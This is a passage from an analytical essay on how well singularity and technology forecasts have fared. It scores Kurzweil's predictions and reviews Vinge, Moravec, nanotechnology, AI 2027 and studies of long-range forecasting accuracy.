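The CRISPR-like enzyme system is closer to the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind. In September, Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents found it after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic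 suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, the agents were searching data that other people had already collected. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. Finding out requires experiments, so the 21 hours cover only the fastest part of the work.

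Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. If it handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. A person could deal with those failures, so the robot might already be useful, but a factory without people would need much better reliability or another robot that could fix the mistakes. Picking and packing is also far easier than building and repairing the factory, which the robots in AI 2027 have to do.

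General-purpose language models are further behind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that isn't specialised for robotics, but a real laboratory would be harder to work in than a simulator.

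### Would the rest of the world keep up?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the wider effects of AI will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organisations take to adopt them. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can hurt people. They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to transform factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole building and reorganised the work.

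The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario like this, in which companies have to customise AI, review its security and train staff before they benefit much from it. A critic of AI 2027 similarly told the Irish Examiner that there is "enormous inertia in the real world".

The usual reply is that AI can do much of this work itself. Amodei expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, controls laboratory robots and tells human assistants what to do. He says the most common misconception about AI in biology is that it will only analyse data. In AI 2027, the AIs watch factory workers through cameras and tell them where to install each part. The AIs work in special economic zones with few regulations, so they don't have to wait for old companies to reorganise.

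Machines already run some laboratories, with mixed results. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified the products. Better AI could well fix that particular problem.

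The reply is strongest for the first working version of a technology. One well-funded organisation could build a molecular factory or scan a brain without waiting for hospitals, schools and small businesses to change. The reply is much weaker for widespread use. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines needs regulators to approve brain nanobots and hundreds of millions of people to accept them, and a superintelligent AI couldn't secure either just by producing a good design. The first nanobot in a brain could therefore come many years before the merger.

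### Which order would be safer?

Bostrom considered the order in which the technologies arrive partly as a question of safety. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers, such as new weapons, and then the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and it goes well, it could help them manage nanotechnology.

Suppose the chance of surviving nanotechnology is 90% and the chance of surviving superintelligence is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. That rises to 80% if superintelligence comes first and completely removes the danger from nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would be safer only if the extra time let people raise the chance of surviving superintelligence above 89%. It might, since Bostrom also thought that researchers needed more time to learn how to control AI. But molecular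 manufacturing would probably also lead to much faster computers, which would make AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

The case for getting emulation first is different, because an emulation would start out with a human mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with emulations would soon change, but that emulations might help people build safe AI. Bostrom expected emulation research to produce brain-inspired AI first, and worried that people would understand that AI poorly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, arguing that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because the partial results would speed up AI.

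Both that worry and the hope behind emulation matter less now that AI has advanced so far without brain maps. Binder thinks emulations could make AI safer only if governments agreed to stop AI development long enough for researchers to build them. Binder gives a 10% chance that emulations would help make AI safer at all and, if they would, a 10% chance that politics would allow such a pause, or 1% overall.

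## How have the singularity writers' dated forecasts fared?

Many of the dates in singularity writers' forecasts have now passed. Kurzweil has the best-documented record. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in short, concrete sentences, and several people have scored his forecasts, with results ranging from 7% to 94% correct.

### Scoring the forecasts for 2009

Kurzweil was one of the first to score these forecasts. In January 2010 a blogger, Michael Anissimov, listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that Kurzweil replied that his book had made 108 forecasts for that year. He called 89 of them entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October he was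 counting 147 forecasts in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the scoring of the 2019 forecasts, first scored ten randomly chosen forecasts himself. He found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He didn't want to rely on any one person's judgment, so he split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers online to score them. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people signed up and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones. They gave 531 scores in all.

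Armstrong allowed Kurzweil's forecasts two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He counted an ambiguous statement as true only if someone reading it in 1999 could have understood it and gained by believing it. Obvious forecasts got full credit, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as a success.

The nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to score, and most statements got only one verdict, so their result is probably less reliable.

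In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 scores, and 24 of them scored every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. One reader of Armstrong's chart put the last figure at 50%, but 52% better fits Armstrong's statement that more than half were strongly wrong.

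| Who scored | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65–67% |

The drop between 2009 and 2019 is what one would expect if forecasts get worse with distance, but the two tests also had different rules. The second test allowed no extra years. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* also told the volunteers to ignore the effects of Covid-19, which had just moved most teaching and many meetings online, as Kurzweil had forecast.

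### Why the scores are so far apart

Most of the gap comes from how people interpret the forecasts' wording. Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. He rated this essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk, and he added that chips with several cores would soon take the number past twelve. He also forecast that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, and cited a jacket with up to 24 pockets for gadgets as evidence.

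Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil read his own words loosely or literally, whichever helped him. Kurzweil defended a forecast of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that he hadn't said they would be common. But he also said that translation by phone was "commonly used" in 2009, even though the first popular apps had come out only that year.

The score for a forecast with several parts also depends on whether the grader scores each claim separately or requires all of them to be right. If a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, it will score 70% on average under the first method but has only a 34% chance of passing under the second.

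Splitting a passage into separate forecasts can also distort the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers scored the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though intelligent roads were not in use. Elsewhere, splitting lowers his score, because one failed forecast counts as four mistakes if three others depend on it.

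Neither kind of judge is neutral. Kurzweil knows about prototypes that ordinary people have never heard of, and he may forget that hardly anyone uses them. The volunteers may not know how far a technology has spread. Both sides can have a point, as with Kurzweil's forecast that a supercomputer would be capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM delivered one in 2012, and three years is a small error for a ten-year forecast. But the fastest machine at the end of 2009 managed about 1.8 quadrillion, so his figure was too high by a factor of eleven.

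The volunteers' scores are still the better guide, because the volunteers had no reputation at stake and Armstrong fixed the rules beforehand. But Kurzweil was right that a critic who lists only the failures gives a false impression. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) considered the forecasts surprisingly good and Kurzweil's assessment of them very inaccurate. Luu is much less impressed in *Futurist predictions*. He checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts that an admirer had cited as proof of 86% accuracy, and found 7% of them accurate.

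### Did the forecasts about software do better?

Armstrong also published *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, with an average for each of the 105 statements about 2019. The two rated most accurate were that there would still be an underclass and that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption, with a database somewhere recording almost every move people made. Both were about old problems continuing, though the privacy statement was a good forecast for 1999. The lowest-rated statements were the five about virtual reality and touch that every volunteer judged false.

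A commenter on Armstrong's earlier assessment suggested in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. The table tests this on 15 of his forecasts for 2019. Their wording comes from several published lists, including *Reinvent Yourself* (2016), *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019* and *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019). A forecast counts as software if it mainly needed better programs. The verdicts are based on a plain reading of each forecast, not on the volunteers' scores.

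| Forecast for 2019 | True in 2019? | True in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | |
| Many reports of computers passing the Turing test, which experts dispute | Yes | Yes |
| People begin to use automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers | Partly | Yes |
| Virtual artists with their own reputations emerge in all the arts | No | Partly |
| Most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | No | Partly |
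| People mostly use computers through gestures and spoken conversation | Partly | Partly |
| The vast majority of transactions include a simulated person | No | No |
| **Everything else** | | |
| A $1,000 computer matches the human brain | No | No |
| Three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes are common in computers | No | No |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | No | No |
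| Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main way to communicate | No | No |
| Fully convincing artificial touch is widely available | No | No |
| Paraplegic people routinely walk with nerve stimulation and exoskeletons | No | No |
| Expected lifespan is over 100 | No | No |
| Most roads have automated driving systems | No | No |
| Most flying weapons are tiny, some as small as insects | No | Partly |

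The commenter seems to be right. By 2026, five of the six software forecasts had come at least partly true, compared with one of the nine others. Fifteen is too few to measure a success rate, and people tend to quote the most striking forecasts, but the difference is large.

One reason the software forecasts fared better than the hardware ones is that software can reach users faster. A company with a program that can hold a conversation can offer it to millions of people within weeks, while a better exoskeleton needs factories, trials and a price that patients or insurers can afford. The software forecasts still went wrong where they depended on people's habits. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009, but people still mostly type, even though speech recognition is now very good.

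Kurzweil foresaw driverless travel but expected the equipment to be in the road. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities using equipment in the car.

Luu attributes the poor hardware forecasts to Kurzweil extending the curve for computing power without looking at what produced it. For decades, smaller transistors had run faster without making the chip hotter. By the time Kurzweil was forecasting even faster growth, chip engineers widely expected this trend to end, and Luu recalls that the issue came up in undergraduate classes. The trend ended in the mid-2000s.

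### Ten years late, or at half speed?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that his predictions are right but too early. Kling partly agrees in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*. About twenty years after Kurzweil wrote his book, Kling could think of few things that had arrived sooner or turned out better than forecast, and many that had arrived later or turned out worse.

There are two versions of the idea. In one, everything arrives ten years late. In the other, everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thought, so the true date is

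1999 + 2 × (forecast year − 1999)

Under both versions, the forecasts for 2009 should have come true by 2019, so their success can't show which version is right. Under the first version, the forecasts for 2019 should come true by 2029 and those for 2029 by 2039. Under the second, the dates are 2039 and 2059. When Armstrong published the 2019 results, one reader gave the first version a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%. Armstrong doubted that any such rule would fit.

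The ten-year version already looks wrong. Of the 15 forecasts in the table, two were clearly true in December 2026. For the rule to hold, the other 13 would have to come true by the end of 2029, including a lifespan of more than 100 and computers built from carbon nanotubes. The half-speed version allows more time, but the delays so far don't follow any one rule. In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. The 20-quadrillion supercomputer was three years late. Dictation is 17 years late and may never become the main way people write.

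Armstrong noted that most of the statements would stay true once they had come true, so the score should rise with time whatever the reason for the delay. Remote teaching is an exception. In 2020 most teaching in many countries took place remotely, as Kurzweil had said it would by 2019, but this stopped being true when schools reopened.

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast is the clearest example of a repeatedly postponed date. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade, after which people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. Luu checked the starting figure and found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the turning point to 2029, and more recently he moved it to 2032. He also said that a diligent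 person already gains four months of life expectancy for each year lived. American life expectancy rose from about 77 years in 2001 to 79 in 2024, or roughly one month per year.

### Does a few years' error matter?

Kurzweil argues that if a predicted event happens four years late, his picture of the future was still right. His critics, he says, claim that he is wrong by decades or centuries, or that the event will never happen.

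This is a fair reply to someone who says that human-level AI is impossible, but it works less well as a defence of Kurzweil's method. He says he began studying trends because most inventors fail through bad timing, and his law of accelerating returns is supposed to supply the timing. Rennie points out that anyone who had built a business on the 1999 dates for self-driving cars or spoken translation could have been in trouble. Dates also matter when events have to happen in a certain order. Nanobots, for example, would have to link people to machines before the machines leave people behind.

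### Vinge, Good and Moravec

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. When friends asked in 2010 whether the singularity was on schedule, he kept the same window. He called the singularity the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring a catastrophe.

The first half of Vinge's forecast was correct, since superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005. Four years of his window remain. AI now solves mathematical problems that defeated the best people, but it has yet to outperform them in nearly every field. Forecasts made in 2026 differ on whether it will do so by 2030, but several put the chance near or above one half, which few AI researchers would have done in 2019. Vinge's forecast could therefore still prove correct after 33 years, which is unusual in this field, although a 25-year range is much easier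 to hit than a single date. Good's bolder forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century was wrong.

Moravec's forecasts about computer hardware did well, but those about robots did not. He expected general-purpose robots, the first of his stages, by about 2000. The Roomba, which went on sale soon afterwards, vacuums floors. Seegrid, a company Moravec helped found, makes self-driving vehicles that move goods around factories and warehouses. These machines are useful, but each does one kind of job. In 2026 a humanoid that packs car parts is still a proof of concept, so the first stage is at least 25 years late.

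His first stage still hasn't fully arrived, but his forecasts for the later stages did better, at least in laboratories. He thought robots might rehearse their actions in an internal simulator by about 2020, and researchers had working versions around then. He expected engineers to begin connecting robots to reasoning programs around 2030, but Google was already controlling robots with language models in 2023.

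### Nanotechnology

The forecasts for molecular nanotechnology have the worst record. When *Wired* asked several researchers for dates in 1995, Drexler predicted a molecular assembler in 2015 and cell-repair machines in 2018. The 2005 article on IEET's site described general-purpose molecular manufacturing as likely within ten years. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that worked from Drexler's ideas, thought it almost certain by 2020 to 2025. Kurzweil expected the full technology around 2025.

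All these dates have passed. So far there is only a microscope that can carry out four kinds of reaction on a silicon surface, mostly at 4 kelvin. The Foresight Institute offers a clear test that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a forecast. Since 1996 it has promised $250,000 to the first people to build both a robotic arm and a simple adding device at the scale of tens of nanometres, and nobody has won.

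A dated forecast is partly a forecast of what people will fund. This weakens any reply from supporters that the dates assumed a serious effort, which hardly anyone funded. The nanotechnology forecasters also had no series of measurements from which they could have seen that they were falling behind.

Neuroscience has a similar case in Markram's forecast of a working model of the human brain within ten years.

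### The Turing test bet

Kurzweil's most famous open forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, put up $20,000 in a bet on the forecast. The stake and any interest will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

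Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on demanding rules, under which three judges each spend two hours with every candidate, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a shorter version. Each judge chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the instructions about personality, they picked it only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they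 weren't just guessing.

This is a real pass of the kind of test Turing described, which involved five minutes of questioning. It doesn't settle the bet, because the bet's two hours of questioning give a judge time to go back to earlier answers and look for contradictions. A program also has to hide abilities that no human foil has, such as translating Finnish and proving a theorem in the same minute. Much stronger models have come out since, but their main handicap may be that developers train them to say they are AI. To win the bet, someone would have to train a model to pretend to be human for hours.

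In Kurzweil's own film, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win their bet, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct". His argument is strong for this forecast, because other people's dates moved towards his over two decades. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when AI experts were polled around 1999, their average estimate was a hundred years, and a fifth of them thought it would never happen. He also cited the forecasting website Metaculus, where the estimate had fallen to 2042. He was still predicting 2029.

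### An early report on AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario is much newer, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numerical forecasts that people could check within months. For example, they expected AI to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, by mid-2025. The best models that summer solved about 75%.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its forecasts for 2025 with what had happened. It found that progress on the measurable items had been about 65% as fast as forecast, and that most of the descriptive forecasts were on track. The project had forecast superintelligence in early 2028, 33 months after publication. If the slower pace continued, it would take about 51 months (33/0.65) and arrive in the summer of 2029.

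The group scored its own forecasts, as Kurzweil did, but its result is easier to believe because it had chosen many of the numbers in advance and it reported a shortfall. However, the result covers less than a year, and progress has since sped up. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's research on better algorithms 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October suggests that AI made research roughly 1.7 times as fast, although METR measured something slightly different and its range is wide. The scenario's hardest claims, about robot factories and an economy that doubles in a year, are not due yet.

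### Should success with AI raise trust in the other forecasts?

Several AI forecasts look much better in December 2026 than they did in 2019, including Kurzweil's predictions of AI companions and teachers, his 2029 date for human-level AI, and Vinge's window. In 2019 the best language models lost track of a story within a page or two, so most of Armstrong's volunteers had good reason to be unimpressed.

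A forecaster who was right about AI when most experts were wrong may still be unreliable on nanobots and life extension, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the forecaster is equally likely to be a generalist, whose forecasts come true 60% of the time in every field, or a software specialist, whose forecasts come true 60% of the time in software and 10% of the time elsewhere. A success in software doesn't help distinguish the two, because both are equally likely to achieve it. Three failures in other fields are strong evidence that the forecaster is a specialist, because a generalist would fail three times in a row 6% of the time (0.4³) and a specialist 73% of the time (0.9³). After those failures, the chance that the forecaster is a generalist falls from 50% to 8%, and the next forecast outside software has only a 14% chance of coming true.

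The numbers are invented, but the real record shows the same pattern. Kurzweil's failed forecasts in medicine, materials and virtual reality are better evidence about his next forecast in those fields than his success with AI is.

The reasons behind a correct forecast also matter. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI rested on cheap brain-scale computers, which have not arrived, and on brain scans, which AI did not use. Heavier spending and text from the internet made up for both. His errors partly cancelled out, but they may not do so for his singularity date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) finds that this date rests largely on extending the hardware trend and on a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society.

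Very capable AI could still bring nanobots and longer lives sooner, but that would not support the dates Kurzweil derived from his curves.

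## How accurate is long-range technology forecasting in general?

Volunteers judged 42% of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be at least mostly true, and 24% of those for 2019. Whether this is a bad record depends on how well other people forecast technology decades ahead. In most studies, between a third and a half of such forecasts come true, but individual results range from 3% to 76%.

### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

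One of the first systematic surveys came from RAND, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US military. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts and received answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels forecast developments up to 50 years ahead in subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space.

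The experts never met, so nobody could sway the others by rank or eloquence. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel first named inventions that the world needed and might achieve, then estimated the probability that each of 49 inventions would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the date by which each expert gave an invention a 50% chance of existing. They told the panel what the majority thought, asked dissenters for their reasons and passed those reasons on before the next round. This procedure, called the Delphi method, is still common.

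Two panels estimated when "man-machine symbiosis", a direct link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence, would arrive. The science panel's median estimate was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010, though at least a quarter of the science panel said it would never happen. The automation panel also expected that by 1990 a machine could score above 150 on standard IQ tests. No implant has extended anyone's intelligence yet, and general-purpose programs that could read such a test, including its diagrams, appeared only in the 2020s.

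Over the rounds, the typical spread of opinion shrank to about five-eighths its original size. This growing agreement does not show that the forecasts were accurate, but the remaining spread was a useful warning of their uncertainty. For an event that the median expert placed x years ahead, the middle half of the estimates ran from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years. An event expected in 2000 therefore had a range of 1988 to 2024, which a single-year forecast leaves out.

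The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A simple extrapolation from 3.1 billion in 1963, at 2% growth a year, gives 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel's forecast.

### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which one of Kahn's biographers called "the fundamental text" of futurology (quoted by Coefficient Giving). It listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. If "very likely" meant 90%, about 90 should have come true, but a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely (Albright 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*).

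In computing and communications, however, about 80% of forecasts succeeded. Albright attributes good long-term forecasts to sustained trends in the underlying technology. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their work lowers costs further.

Two studies for the US Defense Department then tried to find out what makes a forecast accurate. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine attributes of about 300 forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative data were more accurate, and those more than ten years ahead were less accurate. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech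 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 extension by Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, also found that method and time horizon mattered most.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest test of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It covers 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from spaceflight to farming. Researchers extracted 769 forecasts and were able to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

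By this rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Among technology forecasts alone, the rate was 37%. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without fitting numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

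The gap in accuracy between forecasts from measured trends and those from expert opinion is too large to be chance, but the method may not be the cause. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, who asked about breakthroughs such as controlling gravity, while 40 of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population. Forecasting how many people will live in cities is easier than forecasting when something will be invented.

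Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. This doesn't follow for expert opinion, because the statistical test showed only that its low score could have been bad luck.

Unlike the 2013 study, this one found no difference between forecasts 10 years ahead and those more than 20 years ahead. It also found that events were as likely to come early as late, but only among the 236 forecasts whose event had happened. This comparison leaves out another 187 forecasts that had not come true, including any for technologies that had still not arrived. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the suspicion that technology forecasts tend to predict dates that are too early.

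### Futurists and science-fiction writers

Luu graded the futurists on a Wikipedia list whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. Patrick Dixon scored highest at 10%, while Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. For comparison, Luu graded some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets.

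Luu thinks the futurists did worse because they applied one big idea to subjects they barely understood and rarely studied their mistakes, while the better forecasters knew their fields in depth. This is plausible, but Luu admits that picking good forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. Caplan's record also comes partly from betting against other people's unrealistic claims, a method that can't predict a big change until it is already likely.

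Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the most favourable assessment. He wanted forecasters who were famous for something other than being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction. It rated each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and graded its difficulty from 1 to 5. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

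Of the predictions they made at least 30 years ahead, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, but Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

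Karnofsky calls the three "mediocre" overall, but not hopeless. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he has a reason to defend long-range forecasting. His percentages also leave out ambiguous cases. If those count as failures, Asimov falls to 35% and Clarke to 40%. Even so, the results are much better than those Luu found.

### Why the results differ so much

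| Forecasts | Scored by | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND survey, 1964 | Mullins | 61 | 18% |
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | Albright's panel | 100 | Under 50% |
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | Mullins | 32 | 38% |
| All 16 reports, 1964–2000 | Mullins | 435 | 35% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Arb Research | 389 | 44% |
| Three futurists from Wikipedia's list | Luu | Varies | 3–10% |

Vague wording accounts for some of the variation. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a RAND forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer or a program that can only pass IQ tests might count. Another RAND forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which was correct if wide access meant thousands of people, but not if it meant billions.

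The scoring rule can matter even when the wording is clear. One 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong. But the level reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast would count as correct under Mullins's rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to be more than eight years late.

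The choice of forecasts probably affects measured accuracy most. The futurists Luu assessed became famous for predicting dramatic changes, while government reports contain many cautious statements about population. In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported 76% accuracy for forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Without a measure of difficulty, it is unclear whether those forecasters were better than Kahn and Wiener or answered easier questions.

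Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the 2018 study, concluded that little can be learned from such exercises. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to be careful. He was also unconvinced by the estimates of how well random guessing would do. The studies still give a rough idea of what accuracy is normal. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 were about as accurate as other people's, while his forecasts for 2019 were less accurate than most.

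### When can a cost trend be trusted?

Researchers have tested trend forecasts more rigorously on the prices of individual technologies. They pick a past year, fit a trend to the data available by then, forecast later prices and measure the error. Repeating this for many years and technologies shows how large the errors usually are.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues used this method to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost depends on the total quantity Q that manufacturers have ever made:

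cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to past data. With b = 0.32, for example, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by about 20%. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well because production tended to grow exponentially. If Q grows by a fixed percentage each year, Wright's law also implies that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

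J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked in 2016 how large the errors should be. They used 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead is approximately

error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. With shocks of 10% and 15 years of data, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.3 after 5 years, 1.7 after 15 and 2.6 after 30. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks in successive years being related, the errors in their tests on past data matched the model well.

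Good trend forecasts can be more accurate than the predictions of experts who have the same data. Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

The method fails for a technology that nobody has built. There are no past prices, so m is zero and the second term in the formula has no limit. Using another product's trend doesn't help much, because trends differ enormously between products. Solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while coal showed no long-term trend in price and nuclear power became more expensive. An engineer in 1956 could not have known which of these trends a nanobot's price would follow. The datasets also contain only products that somebody made, so we can't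 use them to estimate how many proposed technologies never became products.

Even an accurate cost trend isn't enough to predict how people will use a technology. Luu notes that Dixon was roughly right about the falling cost of phone lines but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread.

### Forecasts of AI

Early AI researchers expected far too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated progress.

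In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. The date was 2060 in a 2022 survey, but moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

The 2023 survey's forecast for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116, which is 69 years after its forecast for tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap makes either forecast weak evidence about the actual date.

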